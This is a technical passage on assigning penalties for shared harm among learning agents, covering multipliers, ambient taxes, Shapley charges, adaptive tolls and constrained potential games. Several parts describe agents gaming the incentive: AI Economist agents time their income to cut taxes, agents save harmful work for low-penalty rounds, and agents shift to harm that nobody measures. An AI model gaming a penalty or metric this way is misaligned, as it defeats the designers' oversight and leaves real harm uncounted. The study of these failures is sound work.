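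Suppose that each of the other three agents varies independently around 2.4 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If agent i stays at 2.4, the standard deviation is about 8.3 for its full penalty and about 2.1 for its marginal charge. Moving to 3 would lower its payoff by 0.36 under either rule. Because the marginal charge has about a quarter of the noise, the agent needs about a sixteenth as many trials to detect that loss. Near the equilibrium, the reduction in trials grows roughly as n², so with forty agents it would be about 1,600-fold.

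The choice of default action affects noise but not incentives. Some defaults cause practical problems. For example, a robot that stands still by default may block a corridor. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) discusses the aristocrat utility, which avoids this problem by comparing the result of the agent's action with the average result of the actions it would normally take. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* explains that all such differences rank an agent's actions in the same order as the group's objective. In the main example, an agent that usually works at 2.4 and tries 3 would face a standard deviation of only about 0.5 under the aristocrat utility.

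Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, tested this kind of credit in teams that act in a fixed order and share one reward. In a simulated team of 16 agents, the mean squared error of each agent's estimated credit was 30 times lower than when all of them learned from the shared reward. In teams of language models writing Python code, the reward lost during training fell by 61%. Their method estimates an agent's effect by regression on past runs, so it doesn't need to rerun the task without that agent. The basic version assumes that the team's reward is a sum of separate contributions. Harm from crowding doesn't fit that assumption, because X²/2 contains a product x_ix_j for every pair of agents. Deshmukh and colleagues also tried a version with pairwise terms, which would fit the main example but not a harm that appears only when three robots meet.

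None of this makes the agents overshoot less. It may make them overshoot more, because noise is one reason to keep steps small, and a designer who removes the noise may then increase the step sizes. The simulated vehicles discussed later, which learn from marginal-cost rewards, are a practical test.

### Splitting a single bill

If the designer multiplied the equal share's weight by four, its equilibrium would be the best outcome, but it would be the full penalty again, with a factor of −1.5. The proportional share at λ = 1.6 also has an equilibrium of 2.4 each, but its factor is about −0.92, so four agents converge on the best outcome by simultaneous best responses. The factor is closer to zero because an agent's own activity raises its marginal penalty twice as much as another agent's does, whereas under the full penalty the two effects are equal. With five agents, however, the weight that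 gives the best equilibrium brings the factor to −1.25, and simultaneous best responses no longer converge.

Gradient learners don't get this benefit. For all four rules in the table, whatever the weight, their largest stable step is one sixth of the equilibrium activity: 0.4 when the agents settle at 2.4, 0.57 at 3.43 and 1 at 6. Among these rules, a designer can therefore give gradient learners a larger stable step only by accepting more harm.

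The proportional share has another justification in the main example, because it equals the Shapley value, a way of dividing a joint result that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. Under this method, the agents join one at a time, and each is charged the harm it adds on arrival, averaged over all possible orders. An agent that arrives when the others present have a combined activity of P adds x_iP + x_i²/2. On average P is S/2, so the charge is x_iX/2, which is the proportional share.

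The two rules differ when harm has another shape. If harm is X³, for example, the proportional charge is x_iX². Agent 1 moves from 0 to 1, agent 2 moves from 1 to 2, and then each moves back, while all other agents are idle. The table shows how each move changes the mover's charge.

| Move | Proportional share | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 from 0 to 1 | +4 | +4 |
| Agent 2 from 1 to 2 | +14 | +13 |
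| Agent 1 back to 0 | −9 | −10 |
| Agent 2 back to 1 | −7 | −7 |
| Sum | 2 | 0 |

Both agents end where they began, so the changes in their private benefits cancel. For the game to have an exact potential, the changes in their charges would have to cancel too, but under proportional division they add up to 2. If harm were X², they would add up to zero. The agents may still settle, but the argument that guaranteed it no longer applies.

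With Shapley charges, the game still has an exact potential whatever the shape of the harm function, provided the task rewards are separate. Agent 2's activity affects how much more agent 1 is charged for doing more only through groups that contain both agents, and those groups count equally in both agents' charges.

Exact Shapley values are hard to compute because they require the harm for every possible group of agents, which is 16 groups for four agents and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred. Shortcuts can assign the penalty to the wrong agents. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) analyses errors in a method that infers from the agents' text which groups would trigger a penalty. In one case, a medical answer lost nine points for not clearly opposing an unproven treatment. Every group drawn from the three agents would have incurred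 the loss, so a Shapley division would assign three points to each agent. The method inferred that only groups containing agent B would incur it, which assigns all nine points to B. In another case, the method confused the agents that triggered a violation with those that avoided it.

### Blame among robots

Rustagi and Saisubramanian's method for dividing a penalty, RECON, avoids this computation by working out how much lower each robot alone could have made the penalty. The robots first plan their tasks without regard to side effects. A central monitor, which knows the penalty function, then calculates the joint penalty for those plans and assigns blame. For each robot, it considers only changes to features that affect the harm and that the robot controls, such as the size of the shelf it carries, and only situations the robots could reach.

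Let R be the present joint penalty, R* the largest possible one and m_i the lowest that robot i could have brought about alone. A tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The monitor calculates

b_i = ½[R* + ε + (R − m_i)]

and charges robot i the amount

B_i = R × b_i / (b_1 + … + b_n).

Suppose R* is 10 and the joint penalty R is 6. One robot could have lowered the penalty to 2, and a second could not have lowered it at all. Their values of b are 7 and 5, so their shares of the penalty are 3.5 and 2.5. The shares always add up to the joint penalty. The R* term also keeps them fairly even, because b_i can range only from half of R* to about R*. As a result, no robot's share is more than about twice another's, and a robot that could not have lowered the penalty still gets a share.

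Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON in three simulated domains. Underwater robots carried chemical samples past coral that several robots together could damage. Kitchen robots had to keep ingredients away from garbage bins, and warehouse robots had to avoid crowding a corridor with large shelves. When half of the robots revised their plans, RECON and its variants produced smaller penalties than the alternatives in all three domains. For 100 robots, RECON took about 12 minutes in the warehouse and 205 in the kitchen, compared with 10 and 174 for difference rewards.

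They also ran the underwater task with two real wheeled robots, on a map where some harm was unavoidable. With no mitigation, 40.3% of the states the robots encountered were harmful. The figure was 38.9% with difference rewards, 46.8% with a "considerate" reward, and 10.3% with a version of RECON that predicts blame in situations it has not yet seen.

The considerate reward thus did worse than no penalty. Rustagi and Saisubramanian attribute this to the joint penalty being smaller with few robots, which makes each robot less cautious. They adapted this reward from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, whose method was mainly for a single learner, so the test is weak evidence about the original method.

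The comparison with difference rewards also needs care, because the 1.4-point improvement over no mitigation is well within the spread of the results, which had standard deviations of 5 to 7 points. In the formula Rustagi and Saisubramanian print, difference rewards subtract the highest penalty the robot could have caused, whereas RECON subtracts the lowest. If they used that formula, the worst offender received zero blame, the same as a robot with no influence, so the result is not evidence against marginal charges in general.

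RECON's main limitation for studying oscillation is that it calculates blame only once, from the original plans, and ends after the robots revise them. If the four agents in the main example revised just once from 12, they would all stop, and the zero harm would look like complete success. The oscillation would show only in later rounds. Rustagi and Saisubramanian recognise that blame based on old plans may not fit the new ones, but they use the predictive version because they think repeating the calculation would take too much computation. They let only the most heavily blamed robots revise, which would help if someone did repeat the calculation, because the factor for the pair is −0.5 when two of the four agents revise and the other two hold still.

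*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) applies its intervention repeatedly, with penalties that scale with each agent's responsibility score, and derives a bound on the remaining harm. It also gives a formula for the smallest sufficient penalty, but the formula doesn't follow from the bound. For any target below 1, the formula gives a larger penalty than the bound requires.

### Choosing together instead of dividing

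If agents overshoot because each acts without knowing what the others are about to do, they could choose their actions jointly. Neighbouring robots do this in *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024). The robots push boxes, and they make a disturbing noise when those in adjacent rooms cross certain surfaces at the same time. Each group of neighbours keeps one table of the long-run penalties for its combined actions. Before every move, the robots exchange messages to find the combination with the lowest expected penalty, considering only actions that don't set back their own tasks too much.

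In one baseline, the equal share, robots learned separately and each received an equal part of its group's penalty. With six robots, coordination removed about 60% of the side effects and the equal share about 50%. The methods differed more in how much they interfered with the robots' own tasks. In a comparison across team sizes, six robots lost an average of 2.6% of their task value with coordination and 9.5% with the equal share. Seven robots on larger grids removed 90% of the side effects by coordinating, but lost 36% of their task value. Both methods converged within 2,000 training episodes, so the equal share gave worse results here but was not unstable.

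The computation needed for coordination rises steeply with group size. A robot on a 5 × 5 grid that is either pushing a box or not has 50 possible states. If it has four moves, a table of every combination of state and move has 200 entries for one robot, 40,000 for two and 8 million for three. Choudhury and colleagues limit this growth by assuming that only small groups interact, and they tested four to seven robots. Rustagi and Saisubramanian reject the approach for large fleets because the joint choice itself becomes intractable. The approach suits noise between adjacent rooms better than a corridor that the whole fleet uses.

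### Charging everyone for total pollution

Economists have studied the full penalty since the 1980s, under the name "ambient taxes". A regulator can measure fertiliser in a river but often can't tell which farm it came from. *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* (Segerson, 1985; published in a journal in 1988) proposed making every farm's payment depend on the total. Farms would pay when pollution exceeded a target and could receive a subsidy when it fell below the target. Each farm would bear the full cost of its own extra pollution, so none could gain by leaving the effort to others.

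The scheme works because it doesn't require the payments to equal the damage, a point Segerson credits to Bengt Holmström. The first table shows this at λ = 1, where the two rules that collect exactly the harm miss the best outcome and the two that reach it collect more. But each farm pays for what its neighbours do, which may be hard to defend politically.

Laboratory experiments with people mostly support the tax. Suter, Vossler and colleagues (2008), in *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters*, found that emissions were close to the social optimum when participants could not communicate and well below it when they could. This may be because participants who communicate can maximise their combined reward. In the main example, four agents doing this under the full penalty would count the harm four times and behave as if λ were 4, which leaves very little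 useful work. Cochard, Willinger and Xepapadeas (2005), in *Efficiency of nonpoint source pollution instruments*, found that a pure ambient tax was efficient and reliable, but a combined tax and subsidy left people worse off than no regulation.

The ranking of the rules reverses when agents can communicate. Agents that maximise their combined reward under an equal share of the penalty count the harm exactly once, so they would each choose 2.4 instead of 6. Sarr, Bchir and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Is the "average Pigouvian tax" robust to the size of the group* with 160 students who could talk every four rounds.

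| Group | Best emissions per person | Equilibrium without cooperation | Observed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 people | 8 | 18 | 8.6 |
| 8 people | 8 | 19 | 10.6 |
| 8 people, lower damage and tax | 13 | 20 | 13.7 |

Cooperation was weaker in the larger groups, except when a person who cooperated alone had less to lose. Independent learners cannot agree to cooperate, so the equilibrium without cooperation is a better prediction of their behavior.

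These experiments used people, who rarely follow the unstable best-response rule. *Environmental Effects of Ambient Charge in Cournot Oligopoly* (Matsumoto, Szidarovszky and Yabuta, 2017) models firms that each pay a fixed rate on total pollution above a standard. This charge lowers each firm's best response by a constant without changing its slope, so it does not affect stability. When firms update in rounds, the limit for stability is therefore 1 + 2/γ firms with or without the charge, where γ again measures how closely their products compete.

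The charge can matter again once firms choose how much to spend on cleaner technology. In the model in *Emission Control in an n-Firm Oligopoly Game with Product Differentiation* (Matsumoto and Szidarovszky, 2025), a firm that produces more also cleans more, which lowers its charge per unit and makes its output more sensitive to its rivals' output. The slope of its best response is −2γ/(4 − θ²), where θ is the rate of the charge. With γ = 0.5 and four firms that all deviate from equilibrium by the same amount, simultaneous best responses multiply that deviation by −0.75 with no charge and by about −1.17 at θ = 1.2. The higher charge still lowers pollution at the equilibrium, but firms that update this way would no longer reach it.

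Adjustment is more stable when firms make it gradually. Szidarovszky, Matsumoto and Molnár (2024), in *N-person Oligopoly with Polluting Firms*, proved that a model with ambient taxes and cleaning costs has a single equilibrium, which is stable under gradient dynamics. *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (2026) designs payments that steer agents that adjust this way to the designer's target from any starting point. The payments balance, and in the long run no agent loses by taking part. One of its simulations has four competing firms whose production pollutes.

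A fixed rate would also end the oscillation in the main example. Suppose each agent gets a penalty of 9.6 for every unit of total activity above 9.6, and a reward of 9.6 for every unit below. An extra unit of its own activity then raises an agent's penalty or reduces its reward by 9.6, whatever the others do, so its best response is always 12 − 9.6 = 2.4. All four agents reach 2.4 in one round. Total activity is then 9.6, so harm is 46 and no agent gets a penalty or a reward.

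To set that rate, the designer must first work out the best outcome, which requires knowing the agents' benefits as well as the harm. The rate also stays at 9.6 when circumstances change. If the owner adds four more robots, all eight work at 2.4 and harm rises to 184, whereas harm at equilibrium under the full penalty would be about 57. Under the full penalty, the marginal cost rises automatically as activity grows, and the agents overshoot because they react jointly to that rise. Under a fixed rate, somebody has to notice the extra harm and raise the rate to about 10.7.

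## What happens when the penalty is adjusted while the agents learn?

A designer can use a rule to adjust the penalty weight λ instead of resetting it by hand. The simplest rule raises λ while harm is above a limit d and lowers it while harm is below d. The designer then doesn't need to know the agents' benefits, which choosing a fixed weight would require. But the rule adds a second feedback loop, because the agents respond to λ as well as to one another, and λ changes with the harm they cause.

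In its standard form, the update after each round is

new λ = λ + κ(H − d),

or zero where this would be negative. The constant κ sets how fast the weight moves. A weight that moves in this way is a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for solving optimisation problems with limits.

### Why the multiplier lags

The multiplier is a running total of how far harm has been above or below the limit, so it keeps rising while harm is above the limit, even if harm is already falling quickly. The multiplier peaks when harm falls back to the limit, and this high penalty pushes harm below it. The multiplier then starts to fall, reaching its lowest point when harm rises back to the limit. It therefore trails harm by about a quarter of a cycle.

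Here the four agents of the main example are gradient learners with a step size of 0.1, and the limit is 46.08, the harm they cause at λ = 1. In each round, the agents and the multiplier react to the previous round. The table shows what happens after a small disturbance.

| κ | Deviation from the limit |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | Fades without swings, halving about every 92 rounds |
| 0.0015 | Fades without swings, halving about every 4 rounds |
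| 0.01 | Swings with a period of about 10 rounds, halving about every 10 rounds |
| 0.02 | Swings that grow |

Increasing the multiplier's adjustment speed from 0.0015 to 0.01 only makes the agents oscillate for longer, so the fastest multiplier does not restore the limit soonest.

The swings start to grow when κ exceeds 12/X³, where X is the total activity that just meets the limit. Here X is 9.6, so the threshold is about 0.0136. The threshold doesn't depend on the number of agents or their step size, as long as the steps are small enough for the agents to settle when the weight is fixed.

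That proviso matters because the multiplier changes the weight. Eighteen agents with a step size of 0.1 converge slowly at λ = 1 and cause harm of about 65. To bring harm down to the limit of 46, the multiplier would have to reach 1.19, but steps of 0.1 are too large once it passes 1.06. The agents then end up alternating between 0 and 1.2 each, and harm averages 117, about two and a half times the limit. Because harm is above the limit, the multiplier rises forever, but a higher weight doesn't end this kind of cycle, so average harm stays at 117.

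A bad start can also hold the agents back for many rounds, a problem control engineers call windup. Suppose the four agents begin at 12 each with λ = 0 and κ = 0.01. Harm is 1,152 for two rounds, which pushes λ to 22. The agents then alternate between doing nothing and working at 1.2, far below the limit, but each such round lowers λ by only about 0.4. More than forty rounds pass before λ falls below 5 and the agents can do more. A cap on λ would shorten the wait, if the designer knows roughly how high λ will need to go.

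### Damping the multiplier

The same swings appear with a single learner. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) trained simulated robots in Safety Gym, where they had to reach goals or press buttons without touching hazards. Each contact adds to a cost, and a multiplier sets the size of the penalty on that cost. The multiplier rises while the cost exceeds a limit. In most environments, the cost either oscillated, or overshot the limit and settled slowly. In one run with a four-legged robot, the cost and the multiplier rose and fell throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart.

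They recognised the standard update as integral control, in which a controller responds to the accumulated error. Engineers usually combine it with two other responses. The full rule is

λ = K_P × (present excess) + K_I × (accumulated excess) + K_D × (latest increase in cost),

again with a floor at zero. The first term is proportional control. It falls as soon as the excess falls, so the penalty eases off before the cost reaches the limit. The third term reacts to a rising cost before there is any excess. Stooke and colleagues let it act only on increases, so that it never slows an improvement. The accumulated term has to stay, because the other two vanish once the cost is steady at the limit, and some penalty is still needed to hold it there.

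Adding the proportional term removed most of the oscillation in the four-legged robot's tasks and kept rewards high. Stooke and colleagues could also stop the oscillation with the accumulated term alone by making K_I large, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robot received less reward. In the four-agent example, a faster multiplier makes the oscillation worse instead. One likely reason for the difference is that Stooke and colleagues divided the robot's whole objective by 1 + λ, so a large multiplier could not enlarge its learning steps, as it could for the eighteen agents.

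A proportional term also helps the four agents if it is small enough. With κ = 0.01 and K_P = 0.01, a deviation halves about every five rounds instead of every ten. Doubling K_P to 0.02 makes the swings grow, because the term reacts to the previous round's excess. The designer therefore has to tune the proportional term as carefully as the multiplier.

Later work has mostly tried to improve on this remedy. *CSPO* (2026) notes that the extra terms reduce oscillation but add more settings to tune. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) has the controller estimate the total disturbance to the cost, including unmodelled effects, and compensate for it. In form, the standard multiplier and the three-term rule are special cases of this method. The method reduced oscillation in simulated tasks but has not yet been tested on real robots.

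Some designers want a different multiplier for each situation, such as a high one in a crowded corridor and a low one elsewhere. A neural network can supply these, but *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that it makes the oscillation worse. The network applies what it learns about a hazard to safe places nearby and penalises them too heavily. The paper proposes a modified training method for the network and proves that the multipliers converge under standard assumptions.

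### A limit that no multiplier can hold

With one learner, there is a right value for the multiplier to settle on. Under fairly general conditions, the best reward the learner can earn within the limit equals the best it can earn under a suitably chosen penalty, a property called strong duality. Alatur and colleagues proved that strong duality can fail with several agents in constrained Markov potential games. These are potential games in which actions change the state of the environment and the agents must together keep an expected cost below a limit.

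The game remains a potential game when all agents face the same multiplier λ. The policies that maximise the potential within the limit form a Nash equilibrium, in the sense that no agent can gain by a change that respects the limit. Even so, a regulator may need to do more than find the right λ and let the agents learn.

The counterexample has two agents and two options. Both agents receive the same reward: 3 if both choose option 1, 4 if both choose option 2, and 2 if they differ. Harm is 1 when both choose option 2 and zero otherwise, and expected harm must not exceed 1/2. If the agents choose option 2 with probabilities p and q, independently of each other, their expected reward is

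3 − p − q + 3pq,

and expected harm is pq. The best they can do within the limit is p = q ≈ 0.71, which earns about 3.09.

Under a multiplier, the quantity to maximise is

3 − p − q + (3 − λ)pq + λ/2.

The last term, the allowance for the permitted harm, doesn't affect anyone's choice. For any λ, the maximum lies at a corner where both agents always choose option 1, the safe one, which gives 3 + λ/2, or both always choose option 2, the unsafe one, which gives 4 − λ/2. The unsafe corner gives the higher value until λ reaches 1, where both give 3.5, and the safe corner does after that. This 3.5 is the lowest maximum for any λ, and the difference between it and 3.09 is the duality gap.

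Suppose the agents can optimise jointly and κ is 0.1. At λ = 0.97 they go to the unsafe corner, where harm exceeds the limit by 1/2, so λ rises to 1.02. They then switch to the safe corner, where harm is 1/2 below the limit, and λ returns to 0.97. The agents keep switching every round, so harm is twice the limit in every other round. Average harm is still exactly 1/2 and average reward is 3.5, which is more than 3.09, so the result might satisfy a designer who cares only about long-run averages. However, if the designer stops training and deploys the agents' current policies, those policies will be either always safe or always unsafe.

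The agents would do as well with a shared coin as they do by switching back and forth. If both chose option 2 on heads and option 1 on tails, they would earn 3.5 with an expected harm of 1/2 in every round. Agents that randomise separately can't coordinate this way, which is why Alatur and colleagues attribute the gap to the requirement that the agents' policies be separate.

Independent agents behave differently again. An agent whose partner chooses option 2 gets 4 − λ for also choosing option 2 and 2 for choosing option 1, so it has no reason to switch until λ passes 2. If both agents start at option 2 with λ = 0 and κ = 0.1, the multiplier rises by 0.05 per round, and the agents cause twice the permitted harm for about forty rounds. Then both switch to option 1. An agent whose partner chooses option 1 gets 3 for choosing it too and only 2 for choosing option 2, at any λ, so both stay there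 as the multiplier falls back to zero over the next forty rounds.

Joint optimisers never settle, while independent agents violate the constraint for a long time and then settle at a reward of 3, close to the best possible. Neither group finds the policy worth 3.09. At a penalty weight of about 1.59, neither agent would gain by departing from that policy while the other keeps to it. But if both drift slightly towards or away from option 2, each gains by moving further in the same direction, so learners move away from this policy even when the weight is exactly right.

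In another example from Alatur and colleagues, two agents cross a 4 × 4 grid towards the same target, and the probability that they collide on the way must stay below 0.1. The multiplier method can return a solution in which they collide every time.

### Staying within the limit from the start

Alatur and colleagues drop the shared multiplier and have the agents change their policies one at a time, starting from policies that respect the limit. In each round, every agent works out how much it could gain by changing its own policy without breaking the limit while the others keep theirs, and only the agent with the largest gain switches. The potential rises with every change, so the process stops at an approximate Nash equilibrium. On the grid, the agents ended up colliding with probability 0.1, just at the limit. Every intermediate step has to respect the limit, because if the method tolerated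 small violations, the agents could get stuck at an unsafe point that is not an equilibrium.

If agents take turns updating, someone must organise the turns. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) presents a method in which all agents update simultaneously. Each agent sees only the state, its own actions and rewards, and the common cost.

1. The agents fix their current policies as a reference point.
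2. Each agent estimates the common cost. If the cost is within the limit by a small margin, the agent takes a small step that improves its own reward. If not, it takes a step that reduces the cost.
3. Every step also pulls the agent back towards its reference policy.
4. After many such steps, the agents adopt a policy from the later part of the sequence as the new reference point and start again.

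The method converges because of the pull towards the reference point. Over the whole range of policies, the potential and the cost can have many peaks and valleys, but close to the reference point the added pull outweighs them, so the problem there has a single solution. The agents also switch directly between improving reward and reducing cost, so there is no running total that could lag behind.

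The guarantee assumes that the agents start with policies strictly within the limit. Near any such policies, there must be others that are safe by at least a fixed margin, so that the agents can't get stuck at the limit. The agents must all face the same cost, because each needs to know whether the limit has been exceeded to choose which kind of step to take. They must also all run the same algorithm and, at the end of each sequence, pick the policy from the same step, which Jordan and colleagues acknowledge may amount to implicit coordination. These assumptions are more realistic for robots in a warehouse with one owner than for robots from several firms sharing a corridor.

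Learning without turns is also slower. Under the proven bounds, halving the error takes about 128 times as many samples, compared with about 32 times for turn-taking. The theorem guarantees that some round will produce an approximate equilibrium, but it may not be the last round.

Jordan and colleagues tested the method on a game in which two, four or eight factories choose between clean and dirty production. Dirty production earns 4 and clean production earns 2, and everyone pays a tax of 4 after any factory has polluted. The test limited how often factories could choose clean production, as a stand-in for a minimum level of output, and did not limit pollution. The factories converged and approximately met the limit. The test therefore supports the claim about convergence under a shared limit, but provides little evidence about limiting harm.

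Neither method gets agents out of a poor starting point. In the two-option game, agents that begin at the safe corner have no reason to move, so they would stay at 3 under either method.

### Tolls that follow the traffic

Economists studied the same problem in congestion pricing. In 2002 William Sandholm proposed tolls that depend on current traffic. If w drivers use a road and each is delayed by ℓ(w), one more driver adds about wℓ′(w) to the others' total delay, where ℓ′ is the slope of ℓ. The toll equals that amount, so a driver's delay and toll add up to the driver's full effect on total delay. With these tolls, total welfare becomes the potential of the game, so welfare rises from any starting point as drivers gradually shift to better options. The authority has to know how delays depend on traffic, but not how much each driver values the trip.

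It matters that the toll is adjusted gradually. In the main example, the corresponding toll is X per unit of activity, because harm rises at that rate. An agent facing a toll p does best at 12 − p. If the toll is always set to the last round's total and all four agents jump to their best response, any error in the total is multiplied by −4 each round. Under the full penalty, the factor was only −1.5, because each agent allowed for the effect of its own activity on the charge.

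Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, let the toll move at its own speed. Two equations describe the system:

new x = (1 − γ)x + γf(x, p)

new p = (1 − β)p + βe(x).

Here f(x, p) is the set of actions the agents' learning rule calls for at the current tolls, such as their best responses. The externality e(x) is the marginal cost of an agent's activity to everyone, minus its cost to the agent. In the main example it is X for every agent. The speeds γ and β are between 0 and 1.

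If the system settles, each toll equals the externality, so each agent bears the full marginal cost of its activity and the equilibrium is the social optimum. The multiplier is a running total, but the toll moves towards the present externality, so the influence of old rounds fades. The designer doesn't have to choose a limit on harm, but must know how steeply harm rises with activity.

If the owner doubled the fleet from four robots to eight, the toll of 9.6 would be too low, and this rule would correct it. With β = 0.1, and if the robots settle before each toll change, the toll rises to 10.56 and then to 10.66, just below the 10.67 that the larger fleet requires.

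If the agents jump to best responses and the toll adjusts in the same rounds, both using the previous round's information, n agents converge when

1/γ + 1/β > n + 1.

For four agents, the two terms must add up to more than 5. Agents that adjust fully in every round (γ = 1) converge if the toll closes less than a quarter of its gap per round. If both speeds are 0.5, the swings grow. The condition is symmetric in the two speeds, so a fast toll with slow agents works just as well in this example. Sandholm's tolls are fast in this way because they follow the traffic immediately, and in some later models tolls can also change faster than drivers' habits.

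Maheshwari and colleagues nevertheless need the toll to change more slowly than the agents learn, because of how their proof works. If the agents learn much faster, they reach the equilibrium for the current toll before it changes much, so the proof can treat them as always being in equilibrium. The result therefore holds for any learning rule that would converge at any fixed toll. *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2022) points out that slow changes also have a practical advantage, because frequent changes to incentives can destabilise a system and put people off taking part.

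The toll must slow down relative to the agents over time, so γ and β both shrink towards zero, with β shrinking faster. For example, if γ is 1/k^0.6 and β is 1/k in round k, the toll moves about one sixth as fast as the agents in round 100 and one fortieth as fast in round 10,000. By then the toll closes only 0.01% of its gap per round, so it barely responds to change, as with other steps that shrink over time.

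If the agents and the penalty keep adjusting at constant speeds, the system can still respond to changes but never settles exactly. In *Dynamic Tolling for Inducing Socially Optimal Traffic Loads*, Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021) studied parallel roads on which drivers arrive and leave at random. If a fraction μ of the traffic leaves in each step and the toll closes a fraction a of the gap to its target, the average squared distance from the optimum eventually stays within a constant multiple of μ + a/μ. A slower toll reduces the second term, but the first remains because traffic is random.

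The 2025 results show that tolls converge from any start in games where each agent's cost is quadratic and depends on a weighted sum of its neighbours' activity, provided the agents' effects on one another are symmetric and not too strong. For road networks, the theorem guarantees convergence only if tolls and traffic start near the optimum, the update speeds are small enough, and drivers at the optimum use every route that is tied for best. It doesn't cover large shocks, such as a road closure.

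On such networks, basing the toll on the externality works in a case where a more obvious method gets stuck. That method changes the tolls a little, checks whether total delay falls, and continues in that direction if it does. Maheshwari and colleagues consider two identical roads on which the delay equals the share of drivers using the road. If the toll on one road is higher by 1 or more, everybody takes the other. A slightly different toll then changes nobody's route, so total delay stays the same and the method stops, although an even split would halve the delay. The externality rule still works because it raises the toll on the crowded road towards 1 and lowers the toll on the empty road towards zero.

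None of this helps if the agents wouldn't settle under a fixed toll. The robots that cycled between two corridors because their learning rate was too high would still cycle if the toll changed slowly.

### Taxpayers and a tax-setter that both learn

These schemes adjust the charge with a simple formula. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation built at Salesforce in which the planner that sets taxes is also a reinforcement learner. Four or ten agents gather materials, trade and build houses in a small world. At the start of each of ten tax years, the planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket, and the revenue is shared equally. The agents learn to maximise their own after-tax income, less the effort of earning it. The planner learns to maximise social welfare, measured for instance as productivity multiplied by equality.

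Training everything at once is unstable because random tax rates early on make sensible work look unprofitable, and the planner can learn nothing from agents that have learned not to work. The designers therefore introduced the difficulties in stages. In the preprint, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) added the cost of labour gradually and brought in taxes later. The planner's first taxes were highly random, so that the agents learned to respond to a wide range of rates before the planner began to optimise. In the first version, *The AI Economist* (2020), the agents first trained without taxes, and then a cap on marginal rates rose steadily from 10% to 100%. In both versions, a bonus for random behaviour kept the planner from committing too early.

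This staged schedule is another form of the two-speed idea, since the agents are well adapted before the planner starts adjusting the taxes. The planner's reward still swung widely early in training, but it settled later. In one four-agent world, the learned taxes improved the balance of equality and productivity by 12% over a standard formula from tax theory. A stable reward curve is still weak evidence of an equilibrium. Rawat (2026) warns in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that such algorithms can converge to poor policies without any sign that something is wrong.

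A planner that learns might also use penalties to move agents from a bad equilibrium to a good one, much as a weight above 2 moved the independent agents out of the unsafe corner. The formulas aren't designed to do this. *Deep mechanism design*, a review of such planners, observes that agents who share a renewable resource often have several equilibria, some that preserve the resource and some that exhaust it.

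The taxpayers in the AI Economist also learned to avoid tax. They couldn't hide income, but they could choose when to earn it. Suppose the tax is 40% on the first 100 of yearly income and 10% on anything above. An agent that earns 100 in each of two years pays 80, while one that earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next pays 50. Zheng and colleagues call this tax gaming and found that the learned taxes raised welfare despite it. Agents under an adjustable harm penalty can also benefit from timing. If λ falls slowly after a period of little harm, an agent that can foresee this will save its most harmful work for the rounds when λ is low.

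## Can a penalty move harm elsewhere instead of reducing it?

A penalty can move harm elsewhere, either temporarily or permanently. The robots that alternated between two corridors moved harm only temporarily, and smaller learning steps could end the swings. The move is permanent when the agents converge on a form of harm that the penalty doesn't measure. The agents don't oscillate in that case, and smaller learning steps only delay the move.

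### Converging on the wrong harm

Suppose each of four agents has one job and two ways to do it. Method A earns 10 and causes 4 units of harm, which the designer measures. Method B earns 8 and causes 9 units, which nobody measures. Every agent loses λ for each unit of measured harm, no matter which agent causes it.

An agent that switches from A to B gives up 2 and removes 4 units from the measured total, which lowers its penalty by 4λ, so it gains by switching once λ exceeds 0.5. The other agents' choices don't change this threshold, because harm here adds up across agents. All four can switch in the same round without overshooting, and none will have a reason to switch back.

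| | λ below 0.5 | λ above 0.5 | λ = 1, both harms measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method chosen | A | B | A |
| Measured harm per agent | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| True harm per agent | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Benefit minus true harm, per agent | 6 | −1 | 6 |

The agents in the middle column have converged on the highest value of the potential, which subtracts only the harm the designer measures. Measured harm falls to zero and stays there, while true harm more than doubles. Raising λ further would change nothing, because the penalty on B is zero at any weight.

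The designer can prevent this without detecting all of B's harm. If sensors register a fraction q of it, an agent compares 10 − 4λ with 8 − 9qλ. At λ = 1, A is the better choice if q is above 2/9, or about 22%. Once q reaches 4/9, no weight makes B the better choice. Below 4/9, a high enough weight always does, so a higher weight requires better sensors. At q = 0.3, for example, the agents move to B when λ passes about 1.54.

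Some displacement is harmless or even useful. If B caused only 1 unit of unmeasured harm, the switch would raise benefit minus harm from 6 to 7 per agent. The result depends on how much harm is added elsewhere for each unit removed, and the best evidence on that comes from electricity pricing and road tolls.

### To another time

Many electricity companies charge less when demand is usually low. Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, tested this on 202 electric cars in Alberta, Canada. They paid one group of owners 3.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour for charging at home between 10 am and 2 pm or between 10 pm and 6 am. The harm they measured was overloading of local transformers, which often serve fewer than a dozen homes each. Few of the owners had neighbours with electric cars, so Bailey and colleagues simulated transformers that each served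 ten of the cars and added typical household demand.

Overloading fell by about 70% in the expensive hours and rose by 133% in the cheap ones. Each period covers twelve hours a day, so these estimates imply that total overloading rose by about a tenth, though the margin of error includes zero. The discount gave everyone the same time to start, and the highest load on a transformer was 24% above that of a control group with no incentive.

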